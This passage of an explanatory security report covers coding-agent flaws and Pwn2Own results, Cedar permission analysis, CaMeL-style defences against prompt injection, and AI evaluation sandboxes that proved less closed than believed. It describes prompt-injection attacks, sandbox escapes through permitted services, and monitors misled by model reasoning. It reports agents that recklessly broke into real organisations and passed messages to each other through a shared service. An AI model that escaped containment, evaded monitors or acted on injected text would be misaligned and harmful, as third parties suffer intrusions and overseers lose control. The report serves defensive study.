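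Rashidi treats these flaws as time-of-check-to-time-of-use races. Strictly speaking, no check had gone out of date, because the software used the project before the check was complete. This is closer to a failure of complete mediation, and it calls for a different test. A tester can find premature actions by opening a hostile project, leaving the prompt unanswered, and watching whether anything runs or connects to the network. Finding an outdated approval requires changing something after the prompt is answered.

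### Files that trusted programs run

On July 20, 2026, Cohen and colleagues published seven findings about Cursor, Codex and two Google products, Gemini CLI and Antigravity. In four of the seven, the agent stayed inside its sandbox and wrote a file that it was allowed to write. A program outside the sandbox then ran the file or obeyed it:

- Cursor's Python extension, which looks for copies of the Python language in a project, ran one that the agent had altered.
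- Cursor's Git extension, which tracks changes to a project, followed settings in a folder that the sandbox's path rules had not recognised as Git's.
- Cursor ran commands from a file of hooks, which are actions that start automatically on certain events.
- Antigravity's editor ran a task that the agent had written into the project's settings.

The sandbox checked each write correctly, but no reference monitor checked what other programs later did with the files. Those programs had the user's full authority and were confused deputies. Like component B in the seL4 example, they needed to check their input, but they were built when people wrote a project's settings and other people reviewed them. The trusted computing base therefore includes every program outside the sandbox that acts on files in the project folder.

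Vaughan (2026), a blogger who writes about Codex, counts four research teams that published working attacks on coding agents within about ten days in July, and says none of them attacked the sandbox directly. This fits the four findings above but understates the flaws in some of the sandboxes. Antigravity's macOS sandbox allowed everything its rules did not forbid, which violates the principle of fail-safe defaults, and its developers had missed features that let an agent run code outside the sandbox. In another finding, Codex, Cursor and Gemini CLI let the agent contact Docker's background service, which has wide powers over the machine and could do things the agent could not.

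NVIDIA's team wants the agent's software to block any change to configuration files, even if the user approves it. This rule should have stopped the attacks through hooks and tasks. But it is itself a denylist, because somebody has to name the files. It could easily have missed Git settings in an unusual folder, and it would not have covered the altered copy of Python, which was a program. The team also recommends, but does not require, running the whole editor and everything it starts in the sandbox. This is a stronger defense, because a helper that runs a malicious file then has no more rights than the agent. However, helpers often need access to things outside the project, so the sandbox has to allow more.

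Pillar sells software that monitors these handovers between an agent and other programs, so it has a reason to emphasize them. The companies' response is better evidence that the problem was real. Cursor fixed all three flaws in the list above that affected it, and Cohen and colleagues report that the flaw involving Docker is also fixed.

### Eleven attempts at Pwn2Own

Pwn2Own is a contest run by the Zero Day Initiative, which buys vulnerabilities, where researchers attack products live for prize money. It introduced a category for coding agents in Berlin in May 2026. Under the rules in *Announcing Pwn2Own Berlin for 2026* (Childs, 2026), an entry had to start from something the contestant controlled, such as a web page or a repository, and exploit a vulnerability in the agent during a common kind of use. Persuading the model to produce forbidden text did not count unless it crossed a security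 boundary. Attacks that needed a mode without permission checks did not count either.

The table adds up the attempts from the daily results in *Pwn2Own Berlin 2026* (Childs, 2026).

| Product | Attempts | Won with new flaws | Duplicates | Failed | Prize money |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Codex | 5 | 3 | 1 | 1 | $90,000 |
| Claude Code and Claude Desktop | 4 | 0 | 4 | 0 | $70,000 |
| Cursor | 2 | 2 | 0 | 0 | $45,000 |

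Ten of the eleven attempts worked, so all three companies' products had flaws that an attacker could reach through ordinary use. The one failure is weak evidence of security, because contestants have only a limited time to get an exploit working. The numbers also can't be used to rank the products, because the contest's organiser, Trend Micro, says it received a record number of entries and had to turn some away (*GenAI Is Both Hunter and Hunted at Pwn2Own Berlin 2026*, 2026).

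A duplicate is an attack that works but uses a flaw the vendor already knows about or another contestant has already shown. All four attacks on Anthropic's products were duplicates. For example, Childs lists a second-day attack on Claude Desktop that used a known flaw. This might reassure Anthropic, since outsiders were not finding anything new, but it would probably reassure users less because the attacks still worked on the day.

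The duplicates also don't show that few flaws remain, since the contestants may have searched in similar ways. Trend Micro asked some of them about their methods. All those it asked had used language models at some point, and many had used them to look for flaws. Trend Micro traces the flaws in all three products to similar causes. Common developer tools have powers that become dangerous when an agent uses them, and agents ask users to accept risks that the users may not be able to judge.

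The first winning attack on Codex used a single flaw and earned $40,000. On the same day, a researcher earned $175,000 for chaining four flaws to escape the sandbox of Microsoft Edge, a browser built on Chromium. The prizes partly reflect how important the organisers consider each target, so the number of flaws is better evidence that Codex had fewer layers of defence than a browser, though one example of each is a small sample. Coding agents were a minor part of the event, which paid $1,298,250 for 47 new flaws according to Childs.

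The contest returned in October, in Ireland. *Pwn2Own Ireland 2026* (Childs, 2026) gives the same rule for coding agents. Ikotas Labs, a company whose researcher had beaten Codex in Berlin, beat it again on the first day. Infosecurity Magazine's *Pwn2Own Hackers Find 32 Zero-Day Vulnerabilities on Day One* (2026) reports that the company used a single argument-injection flaw, in which an attacker's text becomes an extra option for a command. Pillar's finding about Codex's allowlist also involved dangerous options. The two flaws may be unrelated, but OpenAI has good reason to search for more flaws of this kind.

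### Whose mistake is a misleading prompt?

The companies disagree about which reports describe vulnerabilities. The clearest dispute began in February 2026, when the security company Wiz tested how coding agents handle symbolic links. A symbolic link is a file name that leads to another file, possibly in a different folder. Wiz's *GhostApproval* reports that six agents followed such links to files outside the project. An edit that appeared to change a project's settings could instead change a file that controls who may log in to the machine.

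The prompts in Claude Code, Cursor and Antigravity showed the name of the link, not the file it led to. Claude Code's written reasoning had identified the real file, but the prompt omitted it. Augment, another agent, showed no prompt. Windsurf and Amazon Q Developer changed the file first, then offered a way to undo the change.

Anthropic rejected the report as "outside our current threat model". It argued that the user had confirmed that the folder was trustworthy and had then approved the edit. This is consistent with its decision to fix the two flaws in the trust question. Under its rule, Anthropic is responsible for anything a project does before the user trusts it, and the user is responsible for what they approve afterwards. There is a practical case for this rule. A user who trusts a project will probably build and test it, and its scripts can then run with the user's rights, so an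 attacker may gain little from a misleading prompt. A company that accepted responsibility for every bad decision by a user would also have no clear limit to what it had to fix.

Wiz replied that consent means little if the prompt shows the wrong file. Programmers routinely open projects by people they don't know, and approving a folder doesn't mean they have checked every link in it. Amazon, Cursor and Google treated the problem as a vulnerability and fixed it within 83 to 98 days of Wiz's reports. Pwn2Own's rule is also consistent with Wiz's view, since it excludes misleading displays only if they are "unrelated to permission prompts".

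Wiz has the better argument about the prompt. If the user's answer decides whether an agent may write outside the project, the prompt is part of the security boundary and should name the file that will change. A company can reasonably decline to protect users from a project they have chosen to run, but it should not misinform them about what they are approving.

Anthropic's software now does what Wiz wanted, though the two companies disagree about when it started doing so. Anthropic told Wiz in July that it had added a warning about symbolic links in version 2.1.32, on February 5, nine days before it received Wiz's report. Wiz lists the later version 2.1.42 as affected. Both companies could be right if the early warning did not cover the case Wiz tested, but neither has said so.

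Google accepted Pillar's two findings about Antigravity as valid but lowered their rating because they were difficult to exploit. An attacker would have to deceive the user, or the user would have to trust a repository that contained a prompt injection. It is fair to fix a flaw that lets a web page take over a computer before fixing these two. But the difficulty is a weaker reason to consider them unlikely to matter, since much of a coding agent's work is reading other people's repositories.

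A company's decision also affects what its users learn. Amazon's and Cursor's flaws received CVEs, so security teams that follow the CVE catalogue could find out which versions to replace. Anthropic closed its report as "Informative", and Wiz lists no CVE for it. Augment and Windsurf acknowledged Wiz's reports but had released no fix when Wiz published on July 8, more than four months after it first contacted them. Their users learned about the problem at the same time as attackers, and the safest option for users was to avoid running those agents on strangers' projects.

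## Cedar: permission rules checked outside the model

Cedar is an open-source language from Amazon Web Services (AWS) for writing permission rules that software can analyse. An application sends each request to Cedar's authoriser, a program that checks the request against the rules and returns "allow" or "deny". The language is so limited that another program can analyse every request the rules could allow, whereas someone who writes a denylist for a coding agent has no reliable way to find out what it lets through. AWS now uses Cedar to control how agents use their tools.

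### Permit and forbid

Cutler, Disselkoen and colleagues (2024), in *Cedar*, divide a request into four parts. The principal is the user or program that asks, the action is what it wants to do, and the resource is the thing it wants to act on. The context holds other facts, such as the time or the sender's network address. If an agent did the office's bookkeeping, one rule might be:

```
permit (
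  principal == Agent::"bookkeeper",
  action == Action::"read",
  resource in Folder::"invoices"
);
```

The authoriser allows a request if at least one "permit" rule matches it and no "forbid" rule does. It therefore refuses a request that no rule matches, in line with the principle of fail-safe defaults, and one matching "forbid" rule overrides any number of "permit" rules. The order of the rules does not affect the decision.

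Cedar departs from fail-safe defaults in how it handles errors. If a rule causes an error, for example because it refers to a property that doesn't exist, the authoriser ignores the rule. This is safe for a "permit" rule, but ignoring a "forbid" rule can let through a request it was meant to block. Cedar's validator catches most such mistakes in advance by checking the rules against a schema, which describes the application's users, resources and actions. Validation is optional, so an auditor should ask whether the owner uses it.

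### Proofs about a model, tests of the product

The authoriser is part of the trusted computing base of every application that relies on it. *How We Built Cedar* (Disselkoen, Eline and colleagues, 2024) explains that the developers wrote the authoriser's main parts twice, once for production in about 15,700 lines of Rust and once as a model in about 1,700 lines of Lean, a language for writing both programs and machine-checked proofs. The model leaves out the parser, which reads the text of the rules.

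In their Lean model of Cedar, the developers proved that a matching "forbid" rule always overrides any "permit" rule, that a request no rule permits is denied, and that the order of the rules doesn't affect the decision. They also proved that a rule the validator accepts never causes a type error, such as comparing a name with a number.

These theorems are about the model, and Cedar's developers only test whether the Rust code matches it. seL4's developers, by contrast, proved that their C code matches its specification. Cedar's developers considered the tools for proving Rust code too limited, and they didn't want to ship a product in Lean, which few programmers know. Every day a fuzzer runs for six hours on each part under test. It generates millions of rules and requests, gives them to both the model and the Rust code, and reports any difference. This is differential testing, as in Wasmtime,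 except that one of the two versions being compared has theorems proved about it.

| Method | Bugs found | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Proving theorems about the model | 4 | The validator could run forever |
| Comparing the Rust code with the model | 10 | The two versions disagreed about which network addresses were valid |
| Testing properties of the Rust code directly | 11 | A tool that tidies the layout of rules deleted comments |

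When the versions disagree, developers still have to work out which one is wrong. In one of the ten cases, the error was in the model, which rejected a valid network address. In another, the versions measured text length in different units, and the developers dropped the feature because they decided it would confuse users.

Disselkoen and colleagues also list nine bugs that the tests missed. Three needed inputs that the fuzzer was very unlikely to generate, including the bug that made the validator run forever. Another three needed malformed input, but the fuzzer generated only well-formed input, much like the fuzzer that missed Wasmtime's text-conversion flaws. The other three were in functions that the tests didn't cover. The most worrying bug was in the production code that checks whether something belongs to a group, since a mistake there can give the wrong person access.

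The developers also found that reaching every line of code wasn't enough. In a typical run of one generator, 35.5% of the rules' conditions were simply "true" or "false", which tests very little. They added another generator that lowered this to 9.7%.

### One question about every request

Policy analysis covers all possible requests at once, whereas a test covers only one. Software translates the rules into a logical formula whose unknowns are the parts of the request. A solver then either finds values that make the formula true or proves that none exist.

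AWS's *Why Policy in Amazon Bedrock AgentCore chose Cedar for securing agentic workflows* gives an example. A shop's agent may apply a bulk discount to orders of at least 50 items, except for limited editions. Someone then edits the exception so that it applies only to limited-edition orders of more than 200 items. Let *q* be the quantity, and let *L* mean that the order is for a limited edition:

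old rule: *q* ≥ 50 and not *L*

new rule: *q* ≥ 50 and not (*L* and *q* > 200)

The new rule looks stricter because it has an extra condition. A tester who tries a small and a large order of each kind sees no difference:

| Order | Old rule | New rule |
|---|---|---|
| 20 ordinary items | Deny | Deny |
| 60 ordinary items | Allow | Allow |
| 10 limited-edition items | Deny | Deny |
| 250 limited-edition items | Deny | Deny |
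| **73 limited-edition items** | **Deny** | **Allow** |

To find the last row, the analysis looks for a request that the new rule allows and the old rule doesn't. The combined formula simplifies to

*L* and 50 ≤ *q* ≤ 200

and the solver can return any order in that range, such as 73 items. Cedar stores quantities as 64-bit numbers, so a fuzzer that chose them uniformly at random would hit this range about once in 10<sup>17</sup> tries.

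The analysis also looks for a request that the old rule allows and the new one doesn't. Such a request would have to be for something that both is and isn't a limited edition, so the solver proves no such request exists. The owner then knows the new rule allows everything the old one did, and more.

*SymCert* (Torlak, 2026) describes machine-checked proofs that the translation into logic is faithful and that each counterexample is a request Cedar could really receive. The proofs assume the solver is correct. An owner can check a counterexample by giving it to the authoriser, but has no equally easy check when the solver reports that there is none. AWS's production service is a Rust copy of the proved version, and its developers test the copy against the original every day.

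The models and proofs took 663 hours of work, far less than seL4's 11 person-years. Once they existed, modelling five kinds of analysis and proving them correct took one working day. Such quick proofs are possible partly because Cedar has no general loops and its rules can't change data.

### A gateway between an agent and its tools

AWS's *Policy in Amazon Bedrock AgentCore* describes a gateway that checks an agent's calls to remote tools against the owner's Cedar rules before the tools receive them. Once the owner attaches a set of rules, the gateway refuses every call they don't permit. A prompt injection can change which calls the agent makes, but the gateway still applies the same rules to them.

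The gateway also hides tools that the rules would always refuse. This probably reduces risk less than AWS claims. AWS says it removes a whole class of risk because a model can't call a tool it hasn't been shown, but a model could guess the tool's name, and the gateway would refuse the call whether or not the tool was hidden.

The rules cover only traffic that goes through the gateway. An agent that can also run shell commands may be able to reach the same service directly unless egress rules prevent it.

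The rules also depend on the accuracy of the information they receive. In the shop example, a customer's status comes from a login token that the model can't alter, but the quantity and the list of product types come from the model's call. If a prompt injection makes the model leave "limited edition" off the list, the gateway allows the discount. Only the discount tool could then detect that the list doesn't match the order.

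Cedar also doesn't keep track of earlier requests. If a rule permits refunds below $500, an agent can make ten refunds of $499 and pay out $4,990. The application could keep a running total and include it in the context of each request, but the code that keeps the total would then be part of the trusted computing base.

### When every step is allowed

Suppose the office lets its bookkeeping agent read invoices and email suppliers. A dishonest supplier sends an invoice with a hidden instruction to email back the other suppliers' invoices. The agent reads those invoices, which one rule permits, and emails them to the supplier, which another rule permits. The leak comes from combining the two actions, so checking either request alone would not reveal it.

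The agent has become a confused deputy. *Taming Various Privilege Escalation in LLM-Based Agent Systems* (Ji, Wu and colleagues, 2026) illustrates the problem with an Android example. An app without location permission gets the phone's location by exploiting the system's settings app, which has that permission.

Cedar's authoriser correctly treats the agent as the principal of both requests. The supplier whose invoice asked for the email doesn't appear in either request, so no rule about principals can exclude the supplier. Unlike a request in seL4, which can carry a capability, the sentence in the invoice carries none, so the agent acts on it with its own authority.

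Ji and colleagues define a violation as any action beyond the smallest set needed for the user's task. This definition fits the supplier's email well, but they acknowledge that the set is often not known in advance. Their system, SEAgent, instead uses information-flow control, which means it records how information moves between agents, tools and databases and applies rules to the whole path. SEAgent stopped every attack in their benchmarks.

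### CaMeL: a label on every value

CaMeL, which Google DeepMind published in 2025, also uses information-flow control. It separates the model that plans from the model that reads untrusted text, an idea that Simon Willison proposed in 2023. Nikolaou, Eckhoff and colleagues (2026), in *CaMeLoT*, explain it with a request to find Bob's address in a chat channel and send him a message:

1. The privileged model sees the user's request but not the chat. It writes a short program that reads the channel, gets Bob's address from the text and sends the message.
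2. An interpreter, which is ordinary software, runs the program and fetches the chat.
3. The quarantined model reads the chat and extracts the address. It has no tools.
4. The interpreter stores the address with a label that records where it came from and who may read it. Before sending the message, it checks the label against a policy.

If someone in the channel has written an instruction to delete a user account, it has no effect, because the program has no step that deletes accounts. *Can CaMeLs Talk?* (Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues, 2026) calls this control-flow integrity. Untrusted data can affect which branch of the program runs, but it can't add a step.

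An attacker can still influence the data. A false message in the channel might cause the quarantined model to return the attacker's address as Bob's. CaMeL needs the labels so that a policy can refuse to send anything to an address that came from an untrusted source. CaMeL's designers call these labels capabilities, though they describe data, whereas seL4's capabilities grant access to objects.

When a program combines two values *x* and *y* into *z*, the usual rule for such labels is

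sources(*z*) = sources(*x*) ∪ sources(*y*)

readers(*z*) = readers(*x*) ∩ readers(*y*)

In the office, each supplier may read its own invoices. Only the office's staff may read all of them, so only staff may read a summary of the whole folder. If the agent tries to send that summary to a supplier, a policy blocks the call by comparing the recipient with the permitted readers. The policy still checks one call at a time, but the summary's label now records the relevant history.

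The labels don't guarantee that the contents are true. An invoice could still cause the quarantined model to write a misleading summary, which the agent would then deliver to the right person.

### The cost in completed tasks

Debenedetti and colleagues reported in 2025 that CaMeL completed 77% of the tasks in AgentDojo, a benchmark for agents under prompt injection, compared with 84% for an undefended agent. Some loss is hard to avoid because the privileged model has to plan without seeing the data. If a user says "do what the client's email asks", only the email contains the steps, and CaMeL doesn't let the privileged model read it.

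Peters-Gill and colleagues expect the loss in performance to shrink as models get better at planning and writing programs. Other designs may also reduce performance less. In *LACUNA* (Zhao, Xu and colleagues, 2026), a model writes each action as code, and a compiler rejects the code before it runs if it uses a tool that isn't available at that point in the program. The agent solved 76.0% of 392 tasks in one benchmark, about as many as an ordinary agent. But LACUNA's tracking of permissions and data is an optional layer on top of the usual checks, so the result is better evidence about the effect of checking code than about the effect of controlling where data goes.

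### Several agents, each one secure

CaMeL's guarantee applies to a single agent. Peters-Gill and colleagues connected several CaMeL agents and found that the guarantee didn't hold for the group. One agent can treat text as untrusted data and then include it in a request to a second agent, which treats the whole request as trusted instructions. The researchers demonstrated an attack that succeeded even though every agent ran CaMeL. Their remedy, multi-CaMeL, sends instructions and untrusted data between agents through separate channels.

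| Protection | Attacks that succeeded |
|---|---|
| None | 12.9% |
| CaMeL in each agent | 0.2% |
| Multi-CaMeL | 0.0% |

The 0.2% is an average over the attacks in a benchmark, so it doesn't limit the success rate of an attacker who picks an attack that works. The same is true of the failure rates measured on Multics. Multi-CaMeL also reduced the number of completed tasks, though only modestly with the strongest models.

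These experiments used CaMeL without any policies on data, so they tested only whether attackers could change an agent's steps. In a separate test, an attack from earlier research failed in all five trials against CaMeL agents. With 95% confidence, five failures rule out only success rates above about 45%. CaMeL's design is a better reason to trust the result, because the attack needed an extra step and CaMeL doesn't let untrusted data add one.

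### Plans, expired permissions and borrowed authority

Nikolaou and colleagues point out that CaMeL evaluates its policies one tool call at a time, while some requirements concern the whole task, such as getting approval before disconnecting a computer from the network. Their extension, CaMeLoT, checks the privileged model's program before any of it runs. It translates the program into a diagram of possible states and searches for a path that breaks a rule. If it finds one, it gives the path to the model, which tries to repair the program. The diagram simplifies loops, so CaMeLoT sometimes rejects a safe program.

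Permissions can also outlast the need for them. *Lingering Authority* (Santos-Grueiro, 2026) gives the example of a coding agent that needs a second file for one part of its task. A monitor called PORTICO grants a capability for that file when the agent reaches that part and revokes it once the tests pass. In a comparison, PORTICO rejected all 10 attempts to use revoked capabilities, while a version without revocation permitted all 10.

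That is what PORTICO's design should do, and it doesn't show how often agents misuse old permissions in practice. A more useful finding is that, in this small trial, agents were as successful at the tasks with revocation as without it. However, revocation can't undo a read, so an agent could still leak a file's contents through another permitted call. PORTICO also requires knowing in advance which files and effects each call involves, which is difficult for a tool as flexible as a shell.

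*Context-to-Execution Integrity for LLM Agents* (Santos-Grueiro, 2026) addresses the confused deputy problem by limiting what each piece of text may decide. In the office, an invoice might supply a payment's amount, once trusted code has checked it, but it shouldn't choose the bank account, mark the payment as approved or cause a second payment. The system separately checks authority for a call's fields, its effect and the decision to make it, and all three must refer to the same action.

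In 400 trials on code repositories, the agent completed 231 tasks (58%) safely, and no unauthorised action got through. By the rule of three, this puts an upper bound of about 0.75% on the failure rate in similar trials, but the bound doesn't apply to an attacker who looks for a case the checks miss. The agent would probably have failed some of the other 169 tasks even without the checks, so the checks probably account for only some of those failures.

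### Rules that don't say what their authors meant

All these systems enforce rules that people write, and even short rules can contain mistakes. AWS's *Introducing Cedar Analysis* describes a photo-sharing service with a rule that lets people see their own photos and other people's public ones. A developer splits the rule into three to make it easier to read, and one of the new rules forbids access to private photos. Because "forbid" overrides "permit", owners can no longer see their own private photos. Cedar Analysis detects this change in access, which a reader could easily miss.

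That mistake would soon bring complaints, as would another of AWS's examples, a refund rule that requires a customer to be both "Gold" and "Platinum" because its author wrote "and" instead of "or". Customers have little reason to complain about a rule that allows too much, such as AWS's example of a discount that covers every order because it applies to orders of at least 100 items or fewer than 100 items.

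Torlak ran an analysis tool on the eight example applications that Cedar's own developers had published, none with more than 15 rules, and found likely mistakes in three. The mistakes were redundant rules and rules made pointless by others, so they probably gave nobody extra access. But they can still mislead an owner, who might delete a redundant "permit" rule and wrongly believe that this has withdrawn someone's access.

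*CaMeLoT* contains a similar slip. One of its example policies requires that an incident ticket exist throughout a task, and that the agent resolve or escalate it before finishing. *CaMeLoT* translates this into a formula stating that if a ticket is open, it must eventually be closed. An agent that never opens a ticket satisfies the formula but breaks the policy. The formula is only a simplified illustration, but a model checker using it would approve that agent's plan.

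AWS also lets owners describe rules in plain English, which a language model translates into Cedar. Automatic checks then look for rules that refer to nonexistent tools, always or never apply, or contradict each other. If the owner asks for a refund limit of $500 and the model writes $5,000, these checks would not catch the error, because the rule is valid and still allows some refunds and refuses others.

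To catch such a mistake, the owner has to state separately what the rules should achieve and have the solver look for exceptions. For the photo service, one statement might be that nobody except the photo's owner can see a private photo. The faulty rules pass that check because they let nobody see private photos. They fail only if there is also a requirement that people can always see their own private photos.

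## AI test environments and agent sandboxes that were less closed than believed

A correctly written permission rule can still have no effect if the machine that should enforce it is set up incorrectly. In 2026 this happened in tests that measure how well AI models can break into computers. AI companies run these tests in sandboxes that normally have no internet connection. They also turn off the safeguards that keep released models from hacking, to see the most a model can do.

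### An open connection

On July 30, 2026, Anthropic reported that Claude models had broken into the systems of three real organisations during cybersecurity evaluations. According to its report, *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), the prompts told the models that they were in a simulation without internet access, but a wrong setting had left the connection open. Neither Anthropic nor Irregular, the company that had built the test environments, knew about the connection, and the two victims Anthropic had reached by the time of the report had not noticed the break-ins.

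Anthropic found the incidents by searching the records of 141,006 test runs. The search missed a fourth incident, from January, which Anthropic discovered in August while collecting records for METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI models. Anthropic then scanned about 481 million records for signs of internet access and had Claude review the 9.2 million that were flagged. This second search found the same four incidents and nothing else as serious.

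Anthropic also changed its explanation. In July it mainly blamed the set-up, because the models had written that they took the real systems for part of the exercise. By September it had concluded that the models tended to disregard evidence that the systems were real, and had acted recklessly. It still believes that none of this would have happened if the sandboxes had been closed. Trying to reach an outside address from inside the sandboxes before the tests began would probably have exposed the wrong setting, whatever the models believed.

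Anthropic admits in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) that it had relied largely on one layer of defence, the configuration of the environment. It now asks outside evaluators to verify that configuration before every evaluation. It also asks them to write limits as instructions, such as "You should not access the internet", because a statement that there is no internet access may be false.

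### A flaw in a permitted service

OpenAI's sandbox had no such open connection, but its agents could contact a service that downloaded software packages from the internet for them. In July, during a hacking test, the agents got out through previously unknown flaws in that service and went on to break into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models.

OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) states that the company had "tested and validated" the sandbox. This is believable, because the agents had no direct route to the internet, and a tester who tried to open an outside connection would have seen it fail as intended. The problem was the list of permitted destinations. GitLab's *A sandbox is only as closed as what an AI agent can* (2026) explains that if a program can take over a destination on such a list, it can reach whatever that destination can reach.

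OpenAI's first warning came in late May, when an internal team saw an agent reach the internet without permission, but nobody understood how much this mattered. In early July the package service broke down under the agents' activity, and the security team blocked the route it knew about and rebuilt the service. OpenAI resumed the tests on July 7. By the next day agents had found another way out, and the company did not detect the intrusion until July 19.

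Schell had warned the Multics developers about this kind of repair. After the rebuild, the agents could still contact a complicated service with internet access.

The two companies' failures call for different checks. A tester can find a wrong setting by trying a forbidden connection. That test won't reveal an unknown flaw in a permitted service, so the owner has to plan for an attacker taking control of the service. OpenAI now requires two independent layers of network isolation for high-risk programs, one at the sandbox and one in the surrounding infrastructure. It is also isolating, restricting or replacing the services those programs can contact.

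### Vercel and Docker

Companies that sell sandboxes for agents had similar trouble. Vercel Sandbox runs customers' code in small virtual machines. Its firewall runs on the host, where the confined code can't alter it, and checks each connection against the customer's list of approved destinations. Tuttle (2026) wrote in *A sandbox without a network boundary is only half a sandbox*, an August post on Vercel's blog, that hostile code doesn't need to leave its virtual machine if the designers have overlooked one network path. One of his examples was a trusted package service that becomes a relay.

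On October 12 the security company AIR reported that code in a Vercel sandbox could get an approved server to pass data to an unapproved one. The firewall handled only the connection to the approved server, so the traffic looked normal. The approved server became a confused deputy, like the office's accounting server in the first example. Smalley (2026) reports in *Sandbox vulnerability gives rogue AI agents a path to escape* that AIR knew of no attacks. Vercel had no patch and had told AIR that it did not yet know how to make one.

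The report came six weeks after the end of a public challenge. From August 18 to September 1, Vercel (2026) offered outsiders up to $1 million in total for breaking its sandbox, with the firewall explicitly in scope. AIR thought the flaw was old, so it was probably there during the challenge. Either nobody reported it then, or Vercel had still not fixed it by mid-October.

The challenge did expose a flaw in the virtual machine. Cybernews' *Massive zero-day* (2026) reports that independent researcher Paulos Yibelo escaped to the host through KVM, the part of Linux that runs virtual machines in much of the cloud. Vercel paid him $50,000, its highest reward. Google had paid another researcher $250,000 for a KVM escape, and the difference is another reason not to treat a reward as the cost of an attack.

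Docker Sandboxes, which runs coding agents in a virtual machine, could leak secret keys even though the virtual machine's isolation was not broken. The programmer's keys for services such as OpenAI and GitHub stay outside the virtual machine, and a proxy on the host adds the right key to each outgoing request. The programmer approves the addresses that may receive each key. IT之家's *请升级：Docker 沙箱曝泄密漏洞，影响 OpenAI、GitHub 等 AI 服务*, a Chinese news report, explains that on later runs Docker checked only whether the programmer had approved the service, and no longer checked the address. A malicious update to a third-party kit, a package that sets up an agent, could therefore send a real key to an attacker, and the log would show an ordinary permitted connection.

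The flaw, CVE-2026-136998, affected connections to 13 services. PCQuest reports that Peyton Kennedy of the security company Endor Labs found it and demonstrated it with a test key, and that widespread attacks had not been confirmed. Docker fixed it on November 30 in version 0.55.0. The flaw belongs to the same class as the out-of-date approvals in coding agents. Because the key was never inside the virtual machine, a tester who concentrated on escapes from it would have missed the flaw.

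### The confined program as a skilled attacker

An internal package server used to be a tolerable risk in a test environment, because finding a new flaw in one took skill and sustained effort that few of the programs under test were capable of. In December 2026, however, the UK AI Security Institute reported in *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy, our hardest cyber range to date* that both models, with safeguards off and no active defenders, had compromised its hardest simulated company network in every completed run.

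Keeping the code private doesn't restore the safety margin defenders used to have. GitLab notes that the package service in OpenAI's sandbox was closed-source, so the agents found its flaws without the source code, though having it might have made them faster.

An agent can also behave like an attacker without a hostile owner or a prompt injection. In OpenAI's hacking test, agents that were stuck looked for help outside their task. The test had 898 tasks, 198 of which no model had solved. Those 198 made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed in the messages they left for each other in the package service, so an unsolved task was more than 40 times as likely to come up as a solved one. Anthropic now asks evaluators to confirm that every challenge has a solution.

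Vercel's threat model goes further than most by assuming that the customer's code controls everything inside the virtual machine and is trying to get out. This is the right assumption for an agent that can write and run its own programs, even if it usually behaves well, because it may misbehave in one run among thousands.

### Checking a sandbox with one package server

Suppose the office gives its coding agent a sandbox that may contact one package server and nothing else. The language model and the software that passes its commands to the sandbox both run outside it. Before the agent starts work, the office wants to know whether the sandbox is as closed as planned.

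**Inventory.** The office first lists every service the sandbox can reach. The package server is on the list, but so are services that people rarely think of as destinations, such as the one that looks up names and the one that issues login tokens in a cloud. For each service, the office asks what it can contact, what confined code can change on it, and which keys it holds. With an arrow for "can connect to", the package server gives

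sandbox → package server → internet

The office permitted both connections for good reasons, and together they form a way out for anyone who takes over the server.

To break the path, the office can divide the server's work. A downloader fetches packages from the internet and delivers them to a store. The store answers requests but can't open any connection itself:

internet ← downloader → store ← sandbox

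An agent that takes over the store still has no direct way out. It would have to attack the downloader through the store's replies, which is a much narrower route. The sandbox should also be unable to change anything in the store. Otherwise, agents in different sandboxes could leave each other messages there, as OpenAI's agents did.

Tuttle suggests a simpler arrangement in which the owner installs the packages first and removes access to the server before any generated code runs. This is safer, but it doesn't suit an agent that needs another package halfway through a task.

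**Forbidden connections.** Next, someone tries the connections that should fail. The tester needs full control inside the sandbox, because an attacker may gain it.

| Test | Correct result | Fault it could reveal |
|---|---|---|
| Download a package from the store | Succeeds | A sandbox so broken that the other results mean nothing |
| Contact an outside web address | Fails | An open connection, as in Anthropic's tests |
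| Look up an outside name | Fails | A filter that covers only web traffic |
| Send other kinds of traffic, before and after a restart | Fails | A rule that the software doesn't restore |
| Change a package in the store | Fails | A channel between sandboxes |
| Contact an outside address from the store | Fails | A way out through a permitted service |

DNS lookups need their own test because they can carry data to an outside server. The Hacker News' *AI Flaws in Amazon Bedrock, LangSmith, and SGLang Enable Data Exfiltration* (2026) reports that Amazon's sandbox for agents' code allowed lookups in a mode that was supposed to have no network access. Amazon called this intended behaviour and told customers who needed complete isolation to use another mode. OSV's *CVE-2026-12039* (2026) records a similar gap in Docker Sandboxes, where the list of permitted destinations applied to web traffic but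 not to DNS lookups.

A failed connection is evidence that the sandbox works only if the connection would have succeeded without it. The outside server might be switched off, for example. The office should therefore run the same tests from an ordinary machine, where the connections should succeed, and have the outside server log everything it receives.

Each refused attempt should also raise an alarm that reaches someone who can stop the agent. OpenAI now expects staff to pause a run if they can't show within 30 minutes that a severe alert is false. An alarm based on network traffic has an advantage over a monitor that reads the model's reasoning, because that reasoning can mislead the monitor. When Anthropic tried some of its new reasoning monitors on the July incidents, they missed one because the model's reasoning led them to treat the environment as simulated.

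If the package store requires a key, that key should permit only downloads from this store, expire soon, and stay outside the sandbox. The tester tries to use the key for something else, such as uploading a package, and checks that the attempt is refused. If a proxy adds the key to requests, the tester can replace it with a dummy key, change the destination, and check whether the dummy key arrives there. This test would have caught the Docker flaw if someone had repeated it after changing an approved kit.

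Credentials with narrow permissions limit the damage when other checks miss something. Infosecurity Magazine's *Amazon Bedrock AgentCore Flaws Could Expose AWS Credentials* describes two flaws that let attackers run commands inside Amazon's sandbox. The flaws did not let them escape the virtual machine. What they could reach elsewhere depended on the permissions the customer had attached to the sandbox, so a customer who had attached none faced little risk.

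A result applies only to the configuration that the office tested, so the office needs to repeat its tests after updates and restarts. Docker (2026) lists four releases of Docker Sandboxes between November 3 and 24. One of them made the rules for web requests case-insensitive, so a rule that depended on case could begin to allow or refuse different requests. NVD's *CVE-2026-12539 Detail*, from the US government's vulnerability database, describes a block on one kind of traffic that Docker applied when it created a network but not when it rebuilt the network after a restart.

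Repairs need testing too. Amazon's first fix for the commands flaw was incomplete, and the company had to issue a second.

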